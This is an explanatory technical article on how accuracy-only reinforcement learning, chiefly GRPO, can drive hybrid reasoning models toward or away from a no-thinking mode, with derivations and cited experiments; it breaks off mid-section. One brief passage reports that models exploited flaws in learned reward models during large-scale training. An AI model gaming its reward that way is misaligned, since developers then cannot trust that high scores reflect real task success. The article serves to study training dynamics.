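# Why reinforcement learning with accuracy-only rewards can drive reasoning models into a no-thinking mode

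## Background: rewards for correct answers and models that think before answering

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. If asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it lists the primes, adds them up and perhaps checks the addition before stating the result. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, usually ignoring the working, and each update makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. In some training runs, the working grows longer as accuracy climbs. Other runs end in a no-thinking collapse, in which the working shrinks or disappears until the model answers both easy and hard questions straight away.

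### What a reasoning model writes

A response always consists of an opening tag, the reasoning trace, a closing tag and the final answer, in that order, usually with a short worked solution around the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI got a base model to use this layout with little more than an instruction at the start of each prompt to think first and to put the reasoning and answer in separate tags. Traces can be very long. DeepSeek-AI capped responses at 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for most of its R1-Zero model's training, and at 65,536 towards the end.

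The trace contains the exploration, backtracking and checking. The text after the closing tag should contain only the steps that worked and the result. The model learns this separation during training, but nothing in the network enforces it. The model generates each token from all the tokens before it, both before and after the closing tag, so it can continue reasoning after the tag.

### How checked answers train it

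The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how responses are checked. For a maths problem, a simple pattern match extracts the boxed number from the response and compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code against unit tests. The reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. A reward that depends only on this check is an accuracy-only reward. This binary reward is still used, for example in the training objective in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

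The algorithm that turns scores into changes of the model's weights is very often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods kept a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

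$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and the magnitude sets how hard the update pushes.

Say the model answers one question eight times and gets it right six times. The rewards are six ones and two zeros. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response therefore gets $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 = -1.732$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Implementations vary a little. The course documentation of the software company Hugging Face uses the sample standard deviation, which would give +0.54 and −1.62 here, and some developers skip the division and work with +0.25 and −0.75. The two values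 keep the same ratio throughout.)

GRPO then applies that one number to every token of the response. Suppose five of the six correct responses contain careful derivations, and the sixth has an empty trace followed by a lucky guess. Every token in the sixth response gets +0.577, the same as the derivations, including the token that closed the trace before anything was in it. If one of the wrong responses contains three thousand tokens of sound algebra and a slip in the last line, all of the sound algebra still gets −1.732 per token.

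The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. If a share $p$ of the responses in the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With seven of eight correct, these are +0.378 and −2.646. With one of eight correct, the magnitudes swap, so the one correct response gets +2.646 even if it was a lucky guess. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that step.

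Two other parts of the objective limit how much the model changes. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far on one batch of samples, and a penalty term discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. If the reference copy thinks before answering, the penalty would slow the model's shift away from thinking, but Lambert notes that many adaptations of the method for reasoning turn the penalty off.

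*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step and the advantage differs from token to token. For R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI later scored the final answer instead of using learned reward models, because it had seen models exploit flaws in those reward models during large-scale training.

### Which rewards depend on the trace

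Real training runs often add further terms to the accuracy reward, and most of these terms are nearly as blind to the reasoning.

A format reward gives the model credit for following the required structure. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI rewarded putting the reasoning between think tags and gave this reward the same weight as accuracy. (Its paper still describes the reward as based solely on the correctness of final predictions, so "accuracy-only" in the literature can include a format reward.) *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a more typical split of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good format. Such rewards check for the tags, so an empty pair can pass unless a rule requires text between them. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which trains models to avoid unsupported claims in long answers, penalises any response that lacks the closing think tag or whose answer is too short,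 but it sets no minimum length for the reasoning. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains models to search the web, the format term covers only the Markdown structure of the final answer.

Length terms in the reward count tokens regardless of their content. *WideSeek-R1* applies no penalty up to a threshold, then a penalty that rises linearly to a hard limit. *TRACE* (2026) instead rewards length, adding a bonus that grows with the number of sentences and levels off at 1, to counter a bias towards brevity.

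Only a few reward terms depend on what the reasoning contains. *TRACE* scores whether an argument's intermediate states are valid and the transitions between them cohere, and adds this score to an accuracy reward worth 2 points. For the full R1 model, which came after R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI rewarded the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language, which does not check whether the reasoning makes sense. DeepSeek-AI also applied a harmlessness reward to the whole response, but applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning.

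Some developers directly reward models for skipping the reasoning trace. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) gives a correct direct answer a reward of 1.0, a correct answer after thinking slightly less, and any wrong answer −1. If a model stops thinking under a reward like that, or under a heavy length penalty, the reason is clear. It is less clear why a model would stop thinking under an accuracy-only reward, which gives no bonus for skipping the trace.

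### Three forms of the no-thinking mode

The no-thinking mode means answering with an empty, missing or merely perfunctory trace. It comes about in three ways.

A hybrid model, which can answer with or without a trace, may select the mode with the first token it generates, the mode token. Fang and colleagues added a special token for short answers to the vocabulary and trained the model to begin every response with either that token or the opening think tag. Other developers add no new tokens. They end the prompt with the opening tag, so a response that begins with the closing tag has an empty trace. *AdaptThink* (2025) produces direct answers by forcing the closing tag as the first token, and *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two modes by whether the trace is empty. Because a single token among thousands determines the mode, the choice is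 sensitive to how the training loss averages over tokens.

Someone outside the model can also make the trace empty or missing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open hybrid models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When a developer switches thinking off, the chat template (the software that formats a user's message before the model receives it) inserts an empty think block, and the model continues from there. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the flagship models acquired the two modes through fine-tuning on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, and the smaller ones acquired them from the flagships by distillation. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect from a model without such a switch by filling its think block with one sentence announcing that the thinking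 was over. In these set-ups the block is part of the input, so training cannot change it, whereas in a collapse the model itself produces the empty block or leaves out the tags.

Finally, the trace may just shrink, with no switch or clear boundary between thinking and not thinking. Its average length falls from thousands of tokens to a line or two that restates the question. This can happen fast. In an early run in *From Refuse to Richness*, response length dropped sharply within a few training steps because the reward was for factuality, and saying less is an easy way to avoid unsupported sentences.

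These forms amount to a collapse only when the model no longer thinks before answering any kind of question. A hybrid model that answers sums directly but thinks about olympiad problems is working as its developers intended.

### Why the label is not clean

A response in no-thinking mode can still contain plenty of reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B in thinking and no-thinking modes on competition mathematics (MATH500 and AIME24) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and counted reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" across all responses.

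| Benchmark | Mode | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | thinking | 63% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | no-thinking | 24% | 4,062 | 184 |
| MATH500 | thinking | 93% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | no-thinking | 83% | 958 | 646 |
| GPQA | thinking | 59% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | no-thinking | 48% | 1,365 | 616 |

Four thousand tokens is a lot for a direct answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME24 and used no reflection words. Wang and colleagues used another language model to judge the no-thinking outputs of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of them.

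That last figure is weaker evidence of hidden thinking than it looks, because the judge's category covers any chain of thought outside the think block, including an ordinary worked solution. In the table, the no-thinking responses on AIME24 are over a third as long as the thinking ones but have only about 1.5% as many reflection words, which suggests they are mostly long solutions with little backtracking.

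In a more telling, controlled comparison from the same paper, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on direct answers only and another on a mixture of direct answers and thinking traces. On MATH500, the direct-only copy scored 53% with 430 tokens per response and no reflection words. The mixed copy, in its no-thinking mode, scored 77% with 2,971 tokens per response and 64,622 reflection words in total. It had clearly moved its thinking out of the thinking section and into the answer.

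A reward can encourage a model to reason outside its thinking section. Gan and colleagues examined AutoThink, a hybrid model trained with extra reward for correct answers in no-thinking mode. After the first training stage, its AIME24 responses labelled as no-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those labelled as thinking. The model was clearly still reasoning in the responses labelled as no-thinking. A falling share of thinking responses is therefore poor evidence of collapse unless someone has also checked the length and content of the text after the tag.

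### The puzzle

Under an accuracy-only reward, a correct answer scores 1 whether it follows eight thousand tokens of reasoning or none. The amount of thinking doesn't affect the score, yet it does not drift aimlessly during training. R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily as its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although its format reward required only tags. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with an empty think block in every prompt, which kept the model formally in no-thinking mode throughout. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, its accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, its responses grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its text came to resemble the original model's output in thinking mode. In other runs, however, rewarding only the answer has left models with hardly any reasoning trace.

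The accuracy a model gains by thinking presumably matters, but the reward has no term for it. If the reward includes no bonus or penalty for thinking, why should training make the model think more or less often?

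## How a reward for the answer alone decides between thinking and answering directly

With an accuracy-only reward, a model receives reward more often in whichever mode gets more answers right, and this difference is enough to push it towards that mode. The effect depends on how much accuracy thinking adds, so the same reward can increase thinking in one training run and remove it in another.

### The gradient of the choice

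Take a hybrid model that chooses its mode once per response, and suppose that a single number $\theta$ controls the choice. The probability of thinking is the logistic function of $\theta$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

which turns any number into a probability ($\theta = 0$ gives 0.5, and $\theta = 2.2$ gives 0.9). Let $q_T$ be the model's accuracy when it thinks and $q_N$ its accuracy when it answers directly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is

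$$J = p\,q_T + (1-p)\,q_N.$$

The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(q_T - q_N).$$

The last bracket is the accuracy gap, which is the model's accuracy when thinking minus its accuracy when answering the same questions directly. Thinking becomes more likely if the gap is positive and less likely if it is negative. The factor $p(1-p)$ only affects how fast this change happens, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the model uses both modes equally often.

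The gap enters the update through sampling, even though the reward doesn't contain it. Thinking responses occur with frequency $p$ and each moves $\theta$ up by $(1-p)$ times its reward, while direct responses occur with frequency $1-p$ and each moves $\theta$ down by $p$ times its reward. Averaging over both gives the formula above. In effect, the update credits the mode token for an answer that comes thousands of tokens later.

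Wang and colleagues measured a gap of +0.39 for Qwen3-8B on AIME24. If the model thinks 90% of the time, the gradient is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.39 = +0.035$. If thinking lowers accuracy by two points on another set of questions, the gradient at the same thinking rate is $0.09 \times (-0.02) = -0.0018$, which points the other way and is about twenty times weaker.

A gradient that weak is hard to detect in a single batch. With 1,280 responses per step and about half of them correct, random variation in the estimated gradient is around 0.004, more than twice the size of the gradient itself. The AIME24 gradient would stand out immediately, but the weak one would take a few dozen steps to show. Because random errors partly cancel over many steps, the accumulated drift would be about three times the accumulated noise after fifty steps.

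The expression $p(1-p)(q_T - q_N)$ equals the covariance between thinking and being correct, so the result extends beyond a choice between two modes. Training tends to favor any feature of the responses that correlates with correct answers, including gradual features such as trace length. If a model's shorter attempts at a question are right more often than its longer ones, training shortens the trace even without a mode token.

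Thinking and answering directly have to be compared on the same question, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of attempts at a question. Most published statistics on length and accuracy don't make that comparison. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted 450 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to MATH-500 problems by length. Accuracy was 93% in the third and fourth shortest tenths and 44% in the longest tenth. This gap doesn't show which way training would push, because hard problems get both longer traces and more wrong answers, and the 8,192-token cap may have cut off some of the longest attempts.

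The single $\theta$ is a simplification too. A real model computes the probability of thinking from the question, so it could learn to think only where thinking helps. To the extent that it doesn't distinguish between questions, the average gap over the training data determines whether thinking increases or decreases on all of them. With gaps of −0.02 on easy questions and +0.39 on hard ones, the average is positive as long as at least 5% of the questions are hard. Below that, training would reduce thinking on the hard questions as well.

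### Why one mode takes over

Reinforcing a mode makes the model sample it more, which creates more chances to reinforce it. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) argue that even a small edge in reward lets one mode replace the others, because the choice depends on a single discrete token. They call this routing collapse. They add that using only one mode is stable under this kind of training, while using a mix is not.

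The equation supports most of this. The gradient vanishes at both ends, where $p$ is close to 0 or 1. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a constant gap, the number of steps needed to move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ is approximately

$$t = \frac{F(\theta_1) - F(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(q_T - q_N)}, \qquad F(\theta) = 2\theta + e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ and the AIME24 gap, a model that thinks 10% of the time needs 34 steps to reach 50%, while one that thinks 0.1% of the time needs about 2,600. The learning rate changes these numbers but not their ratio. So once a model has nearly stopped thinking, the reward barely pushes it back toward thinking, even if thinking would add 39 points of accuracy.

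In this idealised model, the no-thinking end isn't strictly stable when the gap is positive, because any remaining thinking eventually grows back. Real training differs in two ways that make the no-thinking end closer to stable.

One difference is that GRPO learns about modes only from groups that contain both. If all eight responses to a question have a trace, their advantages compare the traces with each other but not with a direct answer. All eight responses begin with the same mode token and their advantages sum to zero, so their effects on that token's probability cancel, provided the token has the same weight in the loss for every response. Length normalisation breaks this condition. At $p = 0.9$, 43% of groups of eight contain only thinking responses, and at $p = 0.99$, 92% do. As Kassenaar and colleagues point out, subtracting the mean also removes any bonus attached to a mode when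 the whole group uses that mode, so a bonus stops working just when the collapse is nearly complete.

When nearly all responses in a group use the same mode, a single response in the other mode can determine which one the update favors. Suppose a group has seven thinking responses, five of them correct, and one direct response that is also correct. Six of eight are right, so the advantages are again +0.577 for a correct response and −1.732 for a wrong one. The thinking token receives $5 \times 0.577 - 2 \times 1.732 = -0.577$ in total and the direct token receives +0.577, so one direct answer, perhaps correct by luck, moves the model away from thinking. If that answer had been wrong and six of the seven thinking responses right, the update would have favored thinking and been three times as large.

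The other difference is that the accuracies change during training. A mode that produces 90% of the responses also gets 90% of the training, which probably raises its accuracy relative to the other mode's. The modes share weights, so some of the improvement carries over, but training in one mode alone can still improve it a lot. In the run by Zhu and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B only in no-thinking mode raised its accuracy in that mode by 26 points. The original model scored 0.74 when thinking, and if that had stayed the same, the gap between the modes would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.31. So once a model has stopped thinking, further training can also remove much of the extra reward it would get from thinking again.

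### How large the gap is

The AIME24 figure comes from thirty hard competition problems. On the other two benchmarks, MATH500 and GPQA, the same model's gap was 10 and 11 points. When *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on matching English sentences to first-order logic formulas, the two modes differed only marginally, and thinking slightly lowered accuracy on some of the ranking tasks. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained up to 6 points from thinking on those same tasks.

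The gap seems to shrink when a model is already close to a perfect score or is too weak to make use of its own reasoning. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B got 96.1% of examples exactly right without thinking and 97.6% with it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared the two modes in hybrid models that also take images. Thinking lowered the overall score of the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by 2.1 points, but raised the scores of models in the same family with at least 4 billion parameters by 6 to 9 points. The illustrative gap of −0.02 is therefore realistic, at least for a very small model.

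The token limit also affects which mode scores higher. In April 2025, Ma and colleagues compared the two modes at equal token budgets, using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When a response hit the limit, they closed the think block if it was still open and made the model state a final answer. With 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. In the formula, this gap of −0.224 at $p = 0.9$ gives a gradient of −0.020, more than half the size of the AIME24 gradient and opposite in sign. With around 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher with thinking on single attempts.

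Without a token limit, thinking still didn't improve accuracy on two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, MiniF2F and ProofNet, although it used 3.3 to 3.7 times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues couldn't explain this. The tasks aren't easy, since OpenAI's o1 scored only 30% on MiniF2F. On the other benchmarks, thinking was more accurate on single attempts, and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench it was more accurate even with a low token limit. The no-thinking mode caught up when the model had many attempts and only one needed to be right. This matters little for which mode the model learns to use in training, because an accuracy-only reward scores each attempt separately.

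Ma and colleagues changed the prompt and did not train a model, so their results only suggest what training would do. Training might well penalize long traces more than their experiments did. Developers also cap the length of responses during training, and a response that reaches the cap while the model is still thinking usually contains no answer, so it scores 0. Thinking could therefore decline under an accuracy-only reward simply because the cap is too low for thinking to raise the score.

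### Runs in which the same reward increased thinking

On hard mathematics, with a long enough response limit, the formula predicts more thinking, which is consistent with R1-Zero's responses growing longer. But R1-Zero also received a format reward for using think tags. The October 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues are a cleaner test because nothing in the set-up encouraged thinking, and every prompt included an empty think block to prevent it.

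The experiments used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen3 on about 17,000 maths problems. A correct final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Each step used 256 problems with five responses each. The loss was averaged over all tokens in the batch, without the original GRPO's length normalisation, so that normalisation can't be responsible for the result.

Besides counts of tokens and reflection words, two measures tracked how far the models had moved towards thinking. The think win rate uses a fixed copy of the original model to compare how probable a text is as the content of a think block with how probable it is after an empty block. The rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which a response scores as more like thinking than one of the original model's no-thinking responses, so it starts at 50%. The activation shift measures the network's internal state while it processes a fixed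 text, on a scale where 0 is the original model in no-thinking mode and 1 is the original model in thinking mode.

| Model | Mean tokens | Reflection words per response | Think win rate after training | Activation shift after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% | 0.21 |

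All three models also became more accurate. None came close to the 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words that the original models use on the same problems with full thinking.

These measures could also rise together if the models had learned a new skill that merely resembles thinking. Zhu and colleagues tested this with interventions on the 8B model. They first multiplied the weight change from training by different constants, with no further training. At three times the learned change, accuracy reached 0.72, and no multiple exceeded the original thinking mode's 0.74. The models with enlarged changes also began to write a closing think tag, although they had never opened a think block. The reward doesn't depend on this tag, and the original model never produced it in 1,260 no-thinking responses. At the threefold change, it appeared in 51% of responses. Across all the models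 with enlarged changes, its median position was 91% of the way through the text, compared with 92% in thinking mode.

The second intervention swapped activations between the trained and original models during text generation, along eight directions per layer that separate the two modes in the original model. Giving the trained model the original values removed 75% of its accuracy gain, and the reverse swap gave the original model 50% of the gain. Swapping along eight directions chosen only because activations vary most along them removed 22% and transferred 25%, so disturbing the network doesn't fully explain the effect. The third intervention concerned attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. A small share of heads attend to the empty think block and keep the model in no-thinking mode. Much of the change from training passed through these heads,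 and a single head accounted for 44% of the activation shift in the 8B model.

So most of the gain seems to come from thinking that the model could already do. To find out why a reward for answers should bring this thinking back, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training problems from the original 8B model, divided them into groups of five, and compared correct and wrong responses within each group. The correct responses looked more like thinking, with a win rate that was higher by 5.9 percentage points in groups with one correct response and by 1.6 to 2.5 points in groups with two to four. This correlation is small, but it is the covariance across responses to the same question that the derivation requires.

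Across groups, the correct responses with the largest advantages were also the most thinking-like. The win rate fell from 57.8% for the only correct response in a group to 40.5% when four of five were correct. This pattern is less informative because it mostly reflects question difficulty, as harder questions come with both longer working and larger advantages.

Finally, they took one gradient step from the original model with different weights on the responses and measured how far the step shifted the activations towards thinking.

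| Weights on the responses | Change in activation shift |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Correct responses only (positive advantages) | +0.0072 |
| Wrong responses only (negative advantages) | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Every response weighted +1 | +0.0006 |

The shuffled row keeps the same responses and the same set of advantages but changes which response gets which advantage, and the movement towards thinking disappears. The last row shows that training on the model's own text is not enough to produce it either. The shift comes from the link between correctness and thinking-like text. This is a single step on one model, and the mode token could not change because it was part of the prompt. Still, it is direct evidence that an accuracy-only reward can favour thinking without a term that rewards it.

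### A theorem that predicts endless thinking

Zhai and colleagues go further and argue that any reward that ignores length makes models think too much. They treat a problem of difficulty $K$ as one that needs $K$ successful steps. At each point, the policy (the model's rule for choosing its next action) can attempt a step, write filler, or stop and answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and the reward is 1 if at least $K$ steps have succeeded when the policy answers. Under their theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

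The proof takes any policy that stops in finite expected time and changes it to keep making attempts wherever it would have answered with fewer than $K$ successes. Every attempt has the same chance of success, so the new policy reaches $K$ successes with probability 1. The old policy makes a finite number of attempts $M$, and all of them fail with positive probability $(1-s)^M$, so it succeeds less often than the new one.

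This argument has a gap because the formula $(1-s)^M$ assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on their outcomes. The improved policy stops as soon as it has $K$ successes, which takes $K/s$ attempts on average, or six when $K = 3$ and $s = 0.5$. It always succeeds and has a finite expected length, which the theorem rules out for an optimal policy. The theorem therefore holds only for a policy that can't use the outcomes of earlier attempts to decide when to stop.

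A blind policy earns more reward by continuing, but the gain shrinks quickly. With the same numbers, six attempts succeed 66% of the time, twelve 98%, and twenty-four 99.998%. Doubling the length from twelve to twenty-four raises the reward by less than two percentage points, and further doublings add practically nothing. For a policy that can detect when it has finished, extra steps don't change the reward, so training on accuracy alone neither encourages nor discourages rambling.

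Real models are probably somewhere in between. Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces short after each step and forced the model to answer. Across four reasoning models and two maths benchmarks, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the point where the model could already give the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the correct traces. But that point is hard to spot from inside the trace. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number, the text shrank by 68% and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model itself might judge better than this crude rule.

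The theorem also assumes that there is no token limit and that extra steps never do harm. The first assumption fails in the budget experiments above when the limit is tight, and the second is hard to reconcile with the slightly negative gaps on logic tasks and for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim, that an accuracy-only reward favours longer reasoning when more attempts can still turn wrong answers into right ones and there is room to make them. The redundancy figures suggest a risk in the other direction. The first step is enough for many of the problems a model gets right, and a training set full of such problems has a small accuracy gap, however long the traces are.

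### A model in which thinking appears and then vanishes

A second theory reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, June 2025) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for rewards. In the extended model, called a thought MDP, the agent also has a thought state, which influences what it does next, and thought actions, which change only the thought state. A thought action brings no reward, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

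Under these rules an optimal policy never thinks. A policy that thinks for $k$ steps before acting could earn $1/\gamma^k$ times as much by taking the same actions immediately. The model may still think for a while during training. Hanna and Corrado prove that an update switches from acting to a thought action only if the agent's current policy does better from the new thought state than from the old one. The improvement must be large enough to make up for the delay, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the expected reward must rise by more than 11%. Thinking therefore emerges only if the model starts training with abilities that it can use after thinking but not when it acts directly.

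In the paper's example, an agent moves along a corridor of ten positions with a reward at one end. It has two thought states, one in which it walks away from the reward and one in which it walks towards it, and it starts in the first. After one round of improvement, it has learned to think first, by switching its thought state, and then walk. After four rounds, it goes straight to the reward from nearby positions and thinks only when it is far away. After ten, it never thinks. By then, acting directly works as well as thinking first, except that thinking adds a delay.

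Here a reward for success alone produces a no-thinking collapse, so it matters how far the assumptions carry over to language models. GRPO normally has no discount. With $\gamma = 1$, the argument implies indifference between thinking and answering directly, as in the case of Zhai's well-informed policy. But even a discount of 0.01% per token would shrink the gap of 0.39 to about 0.04, given the average response lengths that Wang and colleagues measured on AIME24.

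The corridor agent can also memorise the right move for each position, but a language model has only a limited amount of computation per token and often can't answer directly what it could work out over thousands of tokens. Hanna and Corrado show this with sums of five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 5% right when it had to answer directly and 96% when the prompt included the correct intermediate sums, which left only the last addition to do. All eleven models they tested improved, most of them from close to zero, though the models' own working would have helped less. On questions like these, answering directly doesn't become as accurate as thinking, so thinking should persist. It is most at risk where a model can learn to do without it, for instance on easy questions or on a narrow set of problems that training repeats many times.

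Hanna and Corrado also built a small grid world in which thinking did persist. They first trained an agent to walk to one of two corners, each with its own cue. Then they rewarded it only for visiting both in order, and let it output the cues itself as thoughts. It learned much faster than an agent without that option. Reinforcement learning removed thoughts the agent didn't need and kept those it still used. Thought actions fell from about 30% of its steps to 15%, or roughly two per episode, one cue for each corner.

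### When the gap is zero

If thinking longer adds nothing, the gradient is zero and the formula doesn't predict which mode training will favor. Kassenaar and colleagues produced this case by accident. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 two modes, Short and Long, and trained it on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A correct Long answer earned a fixed reward, while the reward for a correct Short answer started higher but shrank with every token.

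On Countdown, the two modes were almost equally accurate. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and using more tokens did not solve the puzzles that the model failed. In every configuration, the model collapsed into one mode within 30 to 50 steps. It always chose Long without a bonus for Short, and always chose Short when the bonus was too large. Neither intermediate bonuses nor a stronger term for balancing the modes kept both in use.

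In the runs without a bonus, the per-token deduction applied only to Short, so a correct Short answer earned slightly less than a correct Long one. The model also already tended to reason at length before training began. With no gap to outweigh them, these small biases decide the outcome, so the runs don't prove that an accuracy-only reward favours long reasoning. GRPO can also magnify such biases. Suppose all eight responses are correct, and four of them earn 1.00 and four 1.02. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as in a group where half the answers are wrong.

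The collapse into Short didn't mean that the model had stopped reasoning, either. Its Short responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as its Long ones, so the mode token had become a label with no connection to what followed. (For their next method, Kassenaar and colleagues switched to competition mathematics and gave the shorter modes hard token limits.)

### When one mode never appears

The formula also gives zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, however large the gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, found a case where $p$ was close to 0 with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that take images as well as text. As a comparison for TON, their method for training such models to skip unnecessary reasoning, they tried GRPO with just a prompt that encouraged the model to leave the think block empty for simple questions. Across all samples from training and testing, the model skipped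 its reasoning twice on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems, and never on AITZ, a set of phone-navigation tasks. GRPO therefore had almost no skipping to reinforce, and a bonus for skipping would have changed little because almost no responses would have earned it.

The direct answers that training skipped would often have been good enough. In an earlier test on AITZ, 52% of the answers stayed correct without thinking, and another 14.5% were correct only without it. So when a model always thinks under an accuracy-only reward, thinking isn't necessarily better, because training may never have sampled direct answers. Likewise, a model that never thinks may not have sampled answers with thinking.

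TON itself first fine-tunes the model on examples in which a random half of the traces are empty, then applies GRPO with rewards for the answer and the format but none for brevity. The samples then included both modes, and the share of empty traces rose during training on all three benchmarks. On GeoQA, the shift away from thinking came with better answers, as the formula would suggest. The 7B model's responses averaged 112 tokens by the end, compared with 1,069 under ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy was 61% instead of 44%.

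AITZ is harder to explain, because empty traces became more common even though thinking improved accuracy. Separately trained GRPO versions of the 3B model scored 74% with thinking and 58% without. The gap may be smaller within a single model that has practised both modes, or the training algorithm itself may have favoured shorter responses.

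## How length normalisation and shared credit affect the choice of mode

Several researchers whose hybrid models stopped thinking have blamed the training algorithm, GRPO. They argue that it spreads a response's score over all its tokens, so a short response gets more credit per token than a long one and the model learns to prefer short responses. A short calculation shows that this unequal credit mostly changes how fast a model moves between modes, while the accuracy gap between them still sets the direction. But when wrong responses are longer than correct ones, which is common, the unequal credit can reverse the direction.

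### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. The original version then divides the response's loss by its length $L_i$, a step known as length normalisation. Leaving out clipping, the response contributes

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,g_{i,0} \;+\; \frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i-1} g_{i,t}$$

to the update, where $g_{i,t}$ is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely and token 0 is the mode token. If a correct response has an advantage of +0.577 and 4,000 tokens, its mode token gets $0.577/4{,}000 = 0.000144$. In a correct response of 400 tokens, the mode token gets ten times as much.

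Fang and colleagues split the loss this way in *Thinkless* and point out two imbalances. First, the mode token is one term among hundreds or thousands, so training mostly changes how the model writes within a mode and has little effect on which mode it picks. Second, because thinking responses are longer, the token that selects thinking gets less weight than the token that selects a short answer.

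A weak signal by itself should leave the mix of modes roughly unchanged. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested different weights on the mode token in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. At a weight of 1, the ratio between the modes hardly changed during training. At 10, the model learned to choose a mode by question difficulty, and larger weights made it send questions to the thinking mode before its direct answers had time to improve. A collapse needs a steady push toward one mode, so the unequal weights of the two modes are a more likely cause than a weak signal.

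### Two runs that ended without thinking

Fang and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on a long and a short answer to each question, so that it would use both modes about equally often. Then they trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems, with 128 questions per step and eight responses to each. Within 120 steps, fewer than 10 long responses remained, and the model was giving short answers to both easy and hard questions.

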